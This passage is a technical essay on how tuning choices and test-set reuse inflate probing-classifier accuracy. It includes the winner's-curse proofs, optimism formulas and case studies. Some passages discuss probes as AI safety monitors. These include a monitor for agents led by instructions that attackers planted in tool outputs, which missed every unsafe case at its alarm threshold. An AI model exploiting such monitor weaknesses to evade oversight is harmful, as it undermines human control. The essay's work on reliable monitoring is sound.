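# How tuning choices inflate the reported accuracy of probing classifiers

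## What a probe is and what its accuracy is used to show

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier that predicts a property of some input from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that input. The property might be a word's part of speech, whether a sentence is true, or whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. Researchers train probes to find out what information a network carries internally, and developers have started to use them on public language models as monitors that need little compute. In both cases, the evidence is a score, often accuracy, which is the share of unseen examples the probe classifies correctly. The score depends on choices about where and how the probe reads the network, and it tends to be too high when researchers make those choices using the same data on which they compute the score.

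The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of several image-recognition networks, and compared the classifiers to thermometers, which take readings in many places without changing what they measure. Language researchers had already done much the same without using the name. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) cites 2015 work by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings (fixed vectors that represent words).

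### How a probing result comes about

Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model with 32 layers holds information about the truth of the statements it reads. They collect 1,200 statements, half true and half false, and label each one. They then run every statement through the model without changing its weights. At each layer, the model computes an activation, here a vector of 4,096 numbers, for each token (a word or a piece of a word). The researchers save these vectors.

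A statement of twenty tokens yields twenty activations per layer, but an ordinary classifier takes one vector per example. Pooling reduces the activations to one vector, either by keeping only the last token's activation, averaging over all the tokens, or taking the maximum over tokens. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used the last token's activation because the model has processed the whole text by that point.

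Next the group fits the probe. The most common kind is linear, which multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers in the pooled activation h by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. This gives a probe score s = w·h + b, and the probe classifies the statement as true if the score is above some threshold. Fitting means finding the weights w and the constant b that best separate the labelled examples, usually with a penalty on large weights. The strength of this penalty is called the regularisation strength. It is commonly set by a parameter C, where a smaller C means a heavier penalty.

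The researcher has to choose the layer, the pooling method, the classifier family and the value of C, because fitting the probe does not set them. One complete set of these choices is called a configuration.

The group therefore needs its data for three different jobs, and it divides the statements accordingly, with equal numbers of true and false ones in each part:

- 800 statements are training data, which fix the weights of each probe.
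- 200 are validation data, which serve to choose between configurations.
- 200 are test data, which serve only to estimate the performance of the configuration already chosen.

Some authors swap the words "validation" and "test", so it is worth checking how a paper used each part. The *Cross-validation* guide for scikit-learn, a popular Python library, explains why to keep the validation and test sets separate. If someone keeps adjusting a setting such as C until the test score peaks, knowledge about the test set "leaks" into the model, and the score no longer measures performance on new data. For the same reason, if the group rescales the activations, it must compute the means and spreads from the training data alone.

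When labels are scarce, 200 labelled statements are a lot to set aside just for tuning. Cross-validation is the usual solution. The group would merge its training and validation data into 1,000 statements, split them into five folds of 200, fit a probe on four folds and score it on the fifth, and repeat this until each fold has been used once for scoring. The average of the five scores, which draws on all 1,000 statements, then replaces the validation score. The procedure does not use the test data.

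A probe's accuracy is the share of examples it classifies correctly. On a test set of 200 statements, each statement counts for half a percentage point, and guessing gives about 50% when the classes are balanced. Accuracy depends on the classification threshold, unlike AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Hanley and McNeil (1982) showed that, in medical diagnosis, this area is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. For a probe, it is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

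Moving the threshold can change the accuracy without changing the probe or its AUROC. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies three of the five statements correctly. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises that to four out of five.

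### 960 configurations

The group now has to decide which probe to report. It can choose from 32 layers, 3 pooling methods (last token, mean and maximum), 2 classifier families (logistic regression and the linear support vector machine, which penalise mistakes differently) and 5 values of C (0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10). That makes 32 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 960 configurations.

Each part of a search this size is common, and fitting another linear probe takes very little compute once the activations are saved. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a sweep over all 32 layers of a model, using cross-validation on the training data to choose one. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, searched eight layers jointly with the same five values of C. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of emotion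 in a model that handles both images and text, also uses those five values.

The group can take the configuration with the best validation score, run it once on the test data and report the result. *FearCaut-Qwen* describes choosing C this way. Or the group can score all 960 configurations on the test data and report the highest number, which is selection on test data. It could publish either result in the same words, such as "a linear probe reaches 85% accuracy on held-out statements", because both procedures hold the test statements out from the fitting. Readers can tell which procedure produced the number only if the group describes how it chose the configuration.

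### What people conclude from the score

Belinkov notes that researchers have taken good probe performance as a sign of a representation's "quality", or of how "readable" or "extractable" some information is, often without defining these words. They mostly want to show one of three things: that the property can be decoded from the activations, that one layer or model encodes it better than another, or that the probe will work as a detector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists versions of all three among the appropriate uses of probing, though it limits detection to early warning and triage. It lists claiming that the network *uses* the property among the inappropriate uses, because later layers may ignore information that a probe can decode.

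Di Cicco's study illustrates the claim that a property can be decoded from a model's activations. Di Cicco gave a small language model 444 programming tasks and read its activation at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written any code. A linear probe then used these activations to predict whether the code would pass its tests, with a mean test AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, so the activations evidently carry information beyond prompt length. The probe still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco removed from every activation the part that prompt length could linearly predict.

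Inflation probably wouldn't change the conclusion that a signal exists, since lowering 0.881 by a few points would still leave it far above 0.657. But the difference between 0.881 and 0.842, which Di Cicco uses to measure how much prompt length contributed to the probe's performance, is only 0.039, and a modest bias in either score could double or eliminate it. Di Cicco avoided this problem by choosing the layer and C within the training portion of each split, noting that choosing them by test score would inflate the reported performance. The danger is greatest when the true signal is weak or absent. If 960 probes all guess, some will score above 50% on any particular set of 200 test statements, and reporting only the best one would suggest that a property can be decoded when it can't.

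Probe accuracy is used to compare a network's layers. The classic example is Alain and Bengio's study of ResNet-50, an image network, where the probes' error on validation images fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. They published the whole curve, so their conclusion did not depend on one layer scoring well by luck. Many later studies instead compare the best intermediate layer with the output layer. In a 32-layer model, the best intermediate layer is chosen from 31 test scores, any of which may be high by luck, while the output layer has only one score. Choosing the highest score therefore mainly inflates the intermediate layer's accuracy. This can reverse the result, as it did in 9 of 36 comparisons in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of networks trained on brain recordings.

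The same imbalance affects comparisons between methods. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs), auxiliary networks that re-express an activation as a long list of mostly inactive features, make for better probes than the plain activations do. They had many autoencoders to choose from, and they write that if they had kept whichever did best on the test data, "we could be tricked into thinking SAEs outperform baselines". They instead used validation data to choose among all the methods on each of 113 datasets, and found no consistent advantage for the autoencoders. They acknowledge a slight leak, because they chose some autoencoder settings by average test score. That leak could only have favored the autoencoders, so it hardly weakens the negative finding.

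The claim that a probe will work as a detector is the most demanding, because someone will act on it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed monitors that Google has deployed. For each type of probe, they trained 100 copies from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. The copy that did best on the test data was frequently much better than the one they kept, but they could not have identified it without using the test data. Reporting its result would therefore have overstated how well their detector worked. If a probe's reported accuracy is 90% but its true accuracy is 86%, an operator who planned for 10 errors per hundred cases will see 14.

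Even an AUROC that isn't inflated doesn't establish that a detector works well. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) monitored an AI agent for signs that it was about to follow instructions an attacker had planted in a tool's output. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold Gao had fixed in advance to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe action. Gao labels this evidence insufficient because the study called for at least 40 such cases. Still, a high AUROC is compatible with such a result. If the top 5% of harmless examples outscore every harmful one, and every harmful one outscores the rest, the AUROC is 0.95, yet a threshold strict enough to allow fewer than 5% false alarms catches nothing. Inflation adds to the problem by raising a number that was already only a loose guide to what the operator needs.

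### Selection and capacity

Gao's monitor shows that a score can be accurate and still not support what people want to use it for. When researchers use a score to make claims about the network, they therefore need to distinguish an inaccurate score from an accurate one that doesn't support the claim.

Suppose the group that reported 85% later obtains 10,000 fresh statements from the same source, and the chosen probe gets 81% of them right. The reported figure was then four points too high as an estimate. This difference is selection optimism, the reported score of the chosen configuration minus its true performance on new data from the same source. It arises because the group picked the configuration partly on merit and partly because it happened to do well on 200 particular statements.

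Suppose the probe gets 85% of the fresh statements right. The estimate was correct, but the group may still misread it. Belinkov writes a probe's performance as a function of the probe, the network, and the data used to train each. A reader who concludes that "the model represents truth" attributes all of that performance to the network, when some or all of it may be due to the probe. A sufficiently flexible classifier can learn from labelled examples to work out the answer from simpler features, such as which words occur in a statement, and it will keep doing so on new statements. This flexibility is called probe capacity, the range of labelings a probe family can fit whether or not they reflect anything the network represents. Alain and Bengio warned in 2016 that probes with too many features to draw on might fit anything, which would make their readings meaningless.

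The two faults call for different checks. Testing on fresh data exposes selection optimism but does not address capacity, since a flexible probe performs just as well on the fresh data. A control task, which compares the probe's accuracy with its accuracy on randomly assigned labels, addresses capacity but does not turn the best of 960 test scores into a fair estimate. Either fault can occur without the other. A group that fits one large nonlinear probe, with every setting fixed beforehand, has no selection optimism but may still learn little about the network. A group that limits capacity by using only heavily penalised linear probes still reports too high an accuracy if it picks the best of several hundred test scores.

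## Why the best of many test scores is too high

A probe's test score equals its true accuracy plus an error that depends on which statements are in the test set. This error averages zero over possible test sets if the group fixes one configuration in advance. But if the group scores 960 configurations and reports the highest score, it tends to pick one whose error was positive, so the reported score tends to be too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after the bidder who wins an auction by overestimating the prize's value.

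### The proof

Suppose two probes each have a true accuracy of 75%, and each scores either 70% or 80% on the test set, with equal probability and independently of the other. The higher score is 70% only if both probes score 70%, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is 80%. The higher score therefore averages 77.5%, which is 2.5 percentage points above the true accuracy of either probe.

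Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, prove the general case. They work with error rates, but the argument for accuracies is the same. Let S_i be the test score of configuration i and μ_i its true accuracy, which is the average of S_i over all possible test sets. Now pick any configuration j. On every test set the highest score is at least S_j, so on average the highest score is at least μ_j. This holds for every j, including the configuration that is truly best, which gives

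E[max S_i] ≥ max E[S_i] = max μ_i

where E stands for the average over test sets. This is a case of Jensen's inequality: for a convex function, such as the maximum, the average of the function is at least the function of the averages. The two sides differ as soon as luck can change which configuration comes out on top.

The true accuracy of the chosen configuration can't exceed max μ_i, and it will sometimes be lower, because an inferior configuration can score highest by chance. So the average selection optimism is at least as large as the difference between the two sides of the inequality. The proof only requires each score to be correct on average for a configuration fixed in advance, so it also applies to AUROC.

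### How large the optimism is

Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the bias but not its size. Tsamardinos and colleagues list four things that affect the size: the number of configurations, the correlation between their scores, the number of examples, and how much better the best configuration is than the rest. A simple model covers the first three, and the fourth can be added afterwards. The model simplifies one that Hu and Tang (2026) apply in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* to language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever rewrite scores best.

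Suppose K configurations all have the same true accuracy p. On n test statements, each score has a standard error of σ = √(p(1−p)/n), which is the typical distance between the score and p. With p = 0.75 and n = 200 this is √(0.1875/200), or about 0.031. The scores are also correlated, because all the probes face the same statements, and a test set with many hard ones lowers every score. If ρ is the correlation between any two scores, each score is approximately

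S_i = p + σ(√ρ · Z₀ + √(1−ρ) · Z_i)

where Z₀ and all the Z_i are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Z₀ is luck that all configurations share, and Z_i is luck that belongs to configuration i alone. Shared luck raises or lowers all the scores together and has no influence on which one is highest. Picking the winner therefore exploits only the Z_i, and the average optimism is

√(p(1−p)/n) × √(1−ρ) × m_K

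where m_K is the expected maximum of K independent standard normals. It is 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16, 2.07 for 32 and 3.23 for 960. Many texts replace m_K by √(2 ln K), but Hu and Tang warn that this only works for large K. For 32 configurations it would give 2.63, which is 27% too high.

If a group sweeps over 32 equally good layers with independent scores, the optimism is 0.031 × 2.07, or 0.063, so the group would report about 81% accuracy for probes that are right 75% of the time. If the scores are correlated with ρ = 0.9, the optimism is multiplied by √(1−ρ) = 0.316 and falls to 0.020. For all 960 configurations, the optimism is 0.099 with independent scores and 0.031 with ρ = 0.9. The table also includes results for a test set ten times as large and for probes that guess.

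| True accuracy | Test statements | Best of 32, ρ = 0 | Best of 32, ρ = 0.9 | Best of 960, ρ = 0 | Best of 960, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 200 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.099 | 0.031 |
| 0.75 | 2,000 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.50 | 200 | 0.073 | 0.023 | 0.114 | 0.036 |
| 0.50 | 2,000 | 0.023 | 0.007 | 0.036 | 0.011 |

The normal curve only approximates how scores vary on 200 statements. At 75% accuracy it slightly overestimates how often very high scores occur, and an exact calculation would lower the 0.099 by about 0.005. The other figures would change less.

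The optimism depends more on test-set size and correlation than on the number of configurations. Increasing the number of configurations thirtyfold, from 32 to 960, raises the optimism by only a little over half. Ten times as many test statements cut it to less than a third, and so does raising ρ from 0 to 0.9.

A group can estimate ρ from its own saved predictions. If two probes have the same accuracy p, and d is the share of statements that only one of them gets right, then ρ = 1 − d/(2p(1−p)). At 75% accuracy, a correlation of 0.9 means that the probes differ on only 3.75% of the statements, or seven or eight out of 200. Probes on adjacent layers, or with adjacent values of C, may well be that similar. A last-token probe on layer 8 and a mean-pooled probe on layer 25 probably aren't, so a search over the whole grid of 960 should fall between the two columns.

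These figures are averages over many possible test sets, and a single study's result can be far from them. With ρ = 0.9 and 200 statements, the shared luck has a standard deviation of 0.029, which is larger than the average optimism of 0.020 for a 32-layer sweep. In about a quarter of such sweeps, even the highest score would be below the true accuracy. High correlation reduces the bias of the reported score without making it more precise.

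### When there is nothing to find

The formula applies in full when the activations hold no information about the label, because every configuration then has the same true accuracy, 50%. With 960 independent guessers and 200 statements, the best guesser scores about 61% on average. A significance test that ignored the search would give that score a p-value below 0.001. With ρ = 0.9, the best guesser averages only 53.6%, but a correlation that strong requires two guessers to agree on 95% of the statements. Probes that have fitted only noise in layers far apart probably agree less often.

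Varma and Simon (2006) ran this experiment with simulated gene-activity data in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*. Each dataset had 40 samples, 20 per class, and 6,000 features that carried no information about the class. They tuned a classifier by cross-validation, recorded the cross-validation error of the best setting, and then measured the tuned classifier's true error on 20,000 new samples. They repeated this on at least 1,000 datasets for each of two classifiers.

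The true error was 50% by construction. But the cross-validation error of the best setting averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids, a method with one parameter to tune, and 41.7% for a support vector machine with two. These averages were too low by 12.2 and 8.3 percentage points, and the gap exceeded 20 points in 22% of the datasets for shrunken centroids and 25% for the support vector machine. Varma and Simon chose settings by cross-validation score rather than test score, but the problem is the same because the score they used to choose the setting was also the score they compared with the true error. They note that in the paper that introduced shrunken centroids, the parameter was chosen using both the cross-validation error and the test error.

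These numbers are close to what the formula gives for a few independent tries. On 40 examples, the best of ten independent guessers beats chance by 12.2 points on average, and the best of four by 8.1. The comparison is rough, because cross-validation scores don't vary exactly as scores on a separate test set do. Still, Varma and Simon searched wide ranges of settings, with C running from 1/32 to 32,768, and this seems to have inflated the best score no more than a few independent tries would. Nearby settings give nearly the same classifier, so most points on a fine grid add little to the inflation.

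Larger searches can inflate the best score much more. *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (Cory-Wright and Gómez, 2025) cites a 2008 experiment in which Rao and colleagues picked the best of 100,000 candidate classifiers on data with random labels. The selected classifier's cross-validation error averaged 16.8%, while its true error was 50%.

### When some configurations are truly better

In most probing studies the configurations differ in accuracy, which shrinks the optimism. If the probe on layer 20 is right 80% of the time and the probe on layer 3 is right 60% of the time, layer 3 has almost no chance of scoring higher on 200 statements, so including it in the search adds almost nothing to the optimism. If 8 of the 32 layers tie for the best accuracy and the other 24 are far behind, the optimism is roughly that of a search over 8 layers. For independent scores at 75% accuracy, that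 is 0.044, compared with 0.063 for a search over 32 equally good layers.

Hu and Tang's version of the model allows for such differences by treating the true accuracies as normally distributed with standard deviation s. If e = σ√(1−ρ) is the part of the standard error that each configuration has to itself, the optimism becomes

e²/√(s² + e²) × m_K

which is the earlier formula multiplied by e/√(s² + e²). If the true accuracies vary as much as the luck does, so that s = e, about 71% of the optimism remains. With 32 layers whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of five points, 200 test statements and accuracies around 75%, it falls from 6.3 points to 3.3 for independent scores, and from 2.0 to 0.4 at ρ = 0.9.

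The last figure, which suggests that selection on test data is almost harmless, assumes that the true accuracies follow a normal distribution. Hu and Tang checked how well their model predicts the share of a winner's measured lead that is real. Across nine settings, with between 8 and 256 items to select on, the predictions were off by 0.064 on average under the normal assumption and by 0.034 when they used the actual distribution of differences. The normal version overestimated the real share where a few rewrites were very bad, because those rewrites raised s without making the best one easier to identify. A layer sweep can easily have the same shape, with a few early layers near chance and a long plateau of middle layers that are hard to tell apart. In that case, counting the layers on the plateau is better than using the standard deviation of all 32.

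Hu and Tang also measured the inflation directly. In each round, their models proposed four rewrites of an instruction, tested them on the same small set of items, and kept the best if it beat the current instruction. The final score on those items exceeded accuracy on 600 other items by 13 to 20 points when the models selected on 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when they selected on 256. The formula predicts that inflation shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of items, so 16 times as many items should reduce it to a quarter, or about 3 to 5 points. The measured decline was at least that steep.

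Cawley and Talbot (2010) made the standard measurements for ordinary classifiers on real data in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They tested kernel ridge regression, a nonlinear classifier with two settings to tune, on 13 benchmark datasets with training sets of 140 to 1,300 examples. In one procedure, they chose the settings once, using all the examples, and then ran ten-fold cross-validation with those settings fixed. In the other, they chose the settings anew within each fold, without the held-out examples. The first procedure gave a lower error on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, and the difference was more than twice its standard error on 11 of them.

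This is far less than Varma and Simon found, because the datasets were larger, the labels were related to the features, and two settings leave little room for luck. But Cawley and Talbot point out that the bias was often about as large as the differences between competing classifiers. On the breast cancer data, where the bias was largest, the reported error was 26.3% when it should have been 27.5%.

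### The oracle gap

Researchers can't observe selection optimism directly, because they don't know the true accuracy of the probe they chose. If they have both validation and test data, they can compute a similar quantity called the oracle gap. It is the best test score among all configurations minus the test score of the configuration with the best validation score. Papers that warn against selection on test data often report this number. For example, *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* reports an average drop of 0.034 when the layer is chosen by validation score rather than by test score, which is an oracle gap.

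Suppose the configuration with the highest test score gets 85% on the test set and has a true accuracy of 81%, while the configuration with the highest validation score gets 80% on the test set and has a true accuracy of 79%. Selection optimism is the first configuration's test score minus its true accuracy, 85 − 81, or four points. The oracle gap is the difference between the two test scores, 85 − 80, or five points. This gap equals the four points of optimism, plus the two-point difference in true accuracy, minus the one point by which the second configuration's test score exceeds its true accuracy.

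The luck of the validation choice averages out over many test sets, since the test data had no part in choosing it. On average, then,

oracle gap = selection optimism + (true accuracy of the test choice − true accuracy of the validation choice)

The value of the bracketed expression depends on the validation data. If the validation and test sets are the same size and come from the same source, as with the group's 200 and 200 statements, neither estimates true accuracy better. The expression then averages zero, and the gap is a fair measure of the optimism. If the validation set is smaller than the test set, the validation choice tends to be worse than the choice with the top test score, and the gap is larger than the optimism. If the group instead chooses by cross-validation on 1,000 statements, its choice will tend to be better than the one with the top test score, and the gap will be smaller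 than the optimism.

Cawley and Talbot show that tuning on a small validation set can lead to poor settings. They used the same training set of 256 artificial examples throughout and tuned the same kind of classifier on 100 different validation sets of 64 examples each. Depending on the validation set, the chosen settings produced classifiers that ranged from severely underfitted to severely overfitted. With validation sets of 256 examples, the chosen settings clustered much more tightly around the best ones.

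Validation data can also mislead when they come from a different source than the test data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) used a validation procedure to choose layers for probes on an 80-layer language model. For two of the probes, the procedure picked layers 4 and 5, where the probes were weak or close to chance on most of the evaluations. On one evaluation, the probe on layer 4 scored 0.645, while the same kind of probe on layer 22 scored 0.862. A gap that large is probably due more to a bad validation choice than to luck on the test set, so it is not a good estimate of how much selection on test data inflates scores.

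The oracle gap also can't be negative, because no configuration scores higher on the test set than the best one. We should expect a positive gap from a search over many configurations, even if the search has no flaws.

### When one method gets more tries

Inflation can distort comparisons between methods because it doesn't raise every score by the same amount. Raschka (2018) points out in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* that biased estimates keep the same ranking if they are all off equally, for example ten points too low. But the formula for optimism contains K, ρ and n, and two methods tested on the same statements share only n.

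Suppose a new probing method and an old one both have a true accuracy of 75%, and a researcher reports the best test score of each on 200 statements. If the researcher tries 960 configurations of the new method but only the default setting of the old one, the new method will appear better on average by 3.1 points if the scores are correlated at ρ = 0.9, and by 9.9 points if they are independent. Trying the old method on 32 layers reduces the gap to between 1.1 and 3.6 points.

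Comparisons between networks have the same problem if the networks differ in depth. Probing every layer produces 12 test scores for a 12-layer model and 80 for an 80-layer model. If all the layers of both models are equally good, the deeper model gains 0.8 to 2.4 points from its extra scores. This small gain could look like a trend in a study of how probe accuracy grows with model size.

Even when two methods get the same number of tries, their best scores can be inflated by different amounts, because chance raises the best score more when a method's configurations behave very differently from one another. With 32 tries each, the best score is too high by 4.0 points for a method whose scores have a correlation of 0.6, and by 2.0 points for one with a correlation of 0.9.

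Cawley and Talbot found this kind of unfairness in a procedure that many papers had used on their 13 benchmarks. Each benchmark came with up to 100 splits into training and test data. Researchers tuned their classifier on the first five splits, took the median of the five results for each setting, and used those medians on every split. As a result, later test sets included examples they had tuned on. The errors came out too low partly because of this reuse and partly because the median gave steadier settings than tuning on a single split would.

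Cawley and Talbot compared three classifiers. When they tuned each one separately on every split, the classifiers ranked almost equally, with average ranks of 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08. They then evaluated kernel ridge regression by the median procedure and kept tuning the other two on every split. Kernel ridge regression's average rank improved to 1.23, against 2.38 for each of the others, a statistically significant difference. The comparison was still unfair when all the classifiers used the median procedure, because on five of the 13 benchmarks the procedure helped kernel ridge regression significantly more than it helped a Gaussian process classifier. On one of these, a heart disease dataset, it lowered kernel ridge regression's error rate by 1.01 points and the Gaussian process classifier's by 0.27.

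### Reused test sets on ImageNet and Kaggle

One serious objection is that machine-learning researchers have reused the same public test sets for years, far more often than any probing study does. When others checked whether this had inflated the scores, they found little inflation.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested models on new versions of the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 image-recognition test sets, built by repeating the original procedures as closely as possible. Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. A decade of adapting models to the old test images doesn't seem to explain these drops, because the latest models should then have lost the most, and they lost the least. Each point of improvement on the old images went with 1.1 points on the new ones for ImageNet and 1.7 for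 CIFAR-10.

Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. As evidence, they assembled another ImageNet test set from the images that human labellers had recognised most easily, and the models scored about two points higher on it than on the original. They concede that they could not have detected optimism that was the same for every model, since it would lower all the scores on the new images equally and leave the trend intact.

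Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided the problem of harder images by studying 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Kaggle usually splits a competition's test data at random into a public part, on which contestants see their scores throughout, and a private part, which decides the winner at the end. Contestants can adapt only to the public part, so the difference between the two scores shows how much they adapted. Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at the four largest competitions scored by accuracy, which had between 5,859 and 35,247 submissions. Among the top tenth of submissions, public and private scores differed noticeably in two of the four competitions, by about one point, and the public score was higher in only one of those two.

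Later work on Kaggle mostly agrees. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) finds that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variance. But *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on past Kaggle competitions, ranks the agents by private scores because submissions sometimes overfit the public ones.

These findings don't carry over to a typical probe sweep, mainly because their test sets are much larger. Researchers compare ImageNet models on 50,000 images, and the public test sets in the four large Kaggle competitions had between 3,171 and 530,455 examples. At 75% accuracy, the standard error on 50,000 examples is one sixteenth of that on 200. The best of 960 independent and equally good classifiers would therefore score only 0.6 points too high on ImageNet, compared with 9.9 points on a test set of 200 statements. The formula is consistent with studies that find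 less than a point of optimism on very large test sets.

Probing studies often have much less data. Di Cicco had 444 programming tasks in total for training and testing, and Gao had only 38 cases that contained an unsafe action. The Kaggle study offers little evidence about test sets this small. In four of the five accuracy competitions with the largest average differences between public and private scores, the public or private part of the test set had at most 209 examples, or all the data came from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues set these competitions aside as outliers. They had some reason to, because small test sets give noisy scores even without adaptation, and the differences shrank among the very best submissions. They suggest using a test set of at least 10,000 examples. At that size, the best score among 960 configurations with a true accuracy of 75% would be 1.4 points too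 high if the scores were independent and 0.4 points too high at ρ = 0.9.

Similarity between models is another part of the explanation. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. This is a correlation of about 0.6, which reduces the optimism by a little over a third, much less than the sixteenfold difference in standard error does. Probes that read the same network may well be more alike than 66 separately designed image classifiers, which would make the best score in a probe sweep less inflated than the number of configurations suggests.

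The formula assumes that the group fixed its 960 configurations before looking at any test scores. In practice, someone may see that the middle layers do well, add more pooling methods there, and look again. In theory, this can be much worse. Mania and colleagues explain that the possible error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of configurations if they are fixed in advance, but can grow with the square root of the number itself if an analyst builds each new model on earlier test scores. In the reuse studies, thousands of Kaggle contestants had every incentive to do that, but the public scores of the best of them were still close to their private ones, so repeated looking probably adds less than the theory allows. With 200 test statements, though, a single look at a large enough grid is enough to inflate the score by several points.

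## What a flexible probe can fit

The grid of 960 configurations contains only linear probes. With 4,096 weights and only 800 training statements, a linear probe can fit any labels, including random ones. This follows from a counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965. Researchers nevertheless often prefer linear probes because they seem too simple to learn a task on their own.

### Counting the labelings a linear probe can fit

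There are 2^N ways to label N points in d dimensions as true or false. For some of these labelings, a flat surface through the origin separates the true points from the false ones. If the points are in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent, the number of separable labelings is

F(N, d) = 2 × Σ (N−1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to d−1

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Every separable labeling of the first N points stays separable if the new point takes the label of the side it falls on. If a separating surface can pass through the new point, a slight tilt can put the point on either side, so the old labeling yields two new ones. Forcing the surface through the new point removes one dimension, so this happens for F(N, d−1) of the old labelings. Therefore F(N+1, d) = F(N,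 d) + F(N, d−1), and repeating this step gives the sum.

If N is at most d, the sum includes every binomial coefficient, so F(N, d) equals 2^N and all labelings are separable. If N = 2d, exactly half are. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, therefore proposed 2d, or two random examples per adjustable weight, as the natural capacity of a linear classifier.

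The constant b in the probe score means the surface need not pass through the origin. It counts as one more dimension, so the group's probes have d = 4,097. They can separate any labeling of up to 4,097 statements and half of all labelings of 8,194. The separable share falls steeply around that point, from more than 98% at 8,000 statements to about 1% at 8,400.

With 800 statements, the group is far below either limit. If it replaced its labels with coin flips, a linear probe with a light enough penalty would still classify all 800 training statements correctly, so perfect training accuracy is no evidence that the activations contain information about truth.

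Cover also defined a new point as ambiguous if some of the surfaces that separate the training data put it on one side and some put it on the other. When there are no more training points than dimensions, every new point is ambiguous. So for any test statement, one probe that fits the training data perfectly classifies it as true and another classifies it as false. Because a perfect fit alone does not determine these predictions, a real probe's test accuracy depends on two things that Cover deliberately ignored: examples of one category tend to lie close together, and fitting procedures tend to place the surface midway between the categories.

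The pattern-recognition blog 37steps objects that Cover's analysis treats all labelings as equally likely, which real labels never are. The objection is fair for the result on 2d points, but the result for d points holds for every labeling. A perfect fit is informative when the examples far outnumber the dimensions, because random labels would almost never allow it. In *DIRECTPROBE*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) fitted a linear support vector machine to part-of-speech labels and reached 100% training accuracy on four of five language models' representations and 99.97% on the fifth. Their treebank has 1,000 sentences, so its words far outnumber the 768 or 1,024 dimensions of each word's vector. The fit is evidence of structure, although the structure may be little more than which word each vector stands for.

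### Capacity and the test score

A probe's capacity alone doesn't bias its score on untouched test data. The extreme case is a lookup table that stores the 800 training statements with their labels and guesses on everything else. Its training accuracy is 100%, but its test score averages 50%, which is its true accuracy on new statements. Capacity does affect how much of the score is due to the network and how much to the probe.

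Capacity also affects selection optimism indirectly, because flexible probes have more settings to try. Suppose the group adds a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with one or more hidden layers between input and output. Trying three hidden-layer sizes, three rates of dropout (randomly switching off inputs or units during training) and five random starting points gives 45 versions for each of the 96 combinations of layer and pooling, which expands the grid from 960 to 5,280 configurations. For equally good probes with 75% accuracy, tested on 200 statements, the optimism rises only from 3.1 to 3.6 percentage points if the scores still have a correlation of 0.9. If the correlation falls to 0.6 because flexible probes differ more from one another, the optimism rises to 7.1 points.

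A fall in correlation is plausible because a nonlinear probe's result depends on its random starting point. On one task, labelling the meanings of prepositions, Zhou and Srikumar saw the same classifier's accuracy vary by as much as 8% between training runs, so they averaged ten runs.

Taking the best run instead would reintroduce the winner's curse. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to detect lies by four large language models, with 64 runs for each combination of resources. Their contour plots show the run that scored highest on the test set. Eight of the random seeds also redrew the split into training and test statements, so the best run may have scored well partly because its test set was easy. That can't happen when all configurations are tested on the same statements. The line plots show the mean of the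 64 runs and don't have this problem.

### Control tasks

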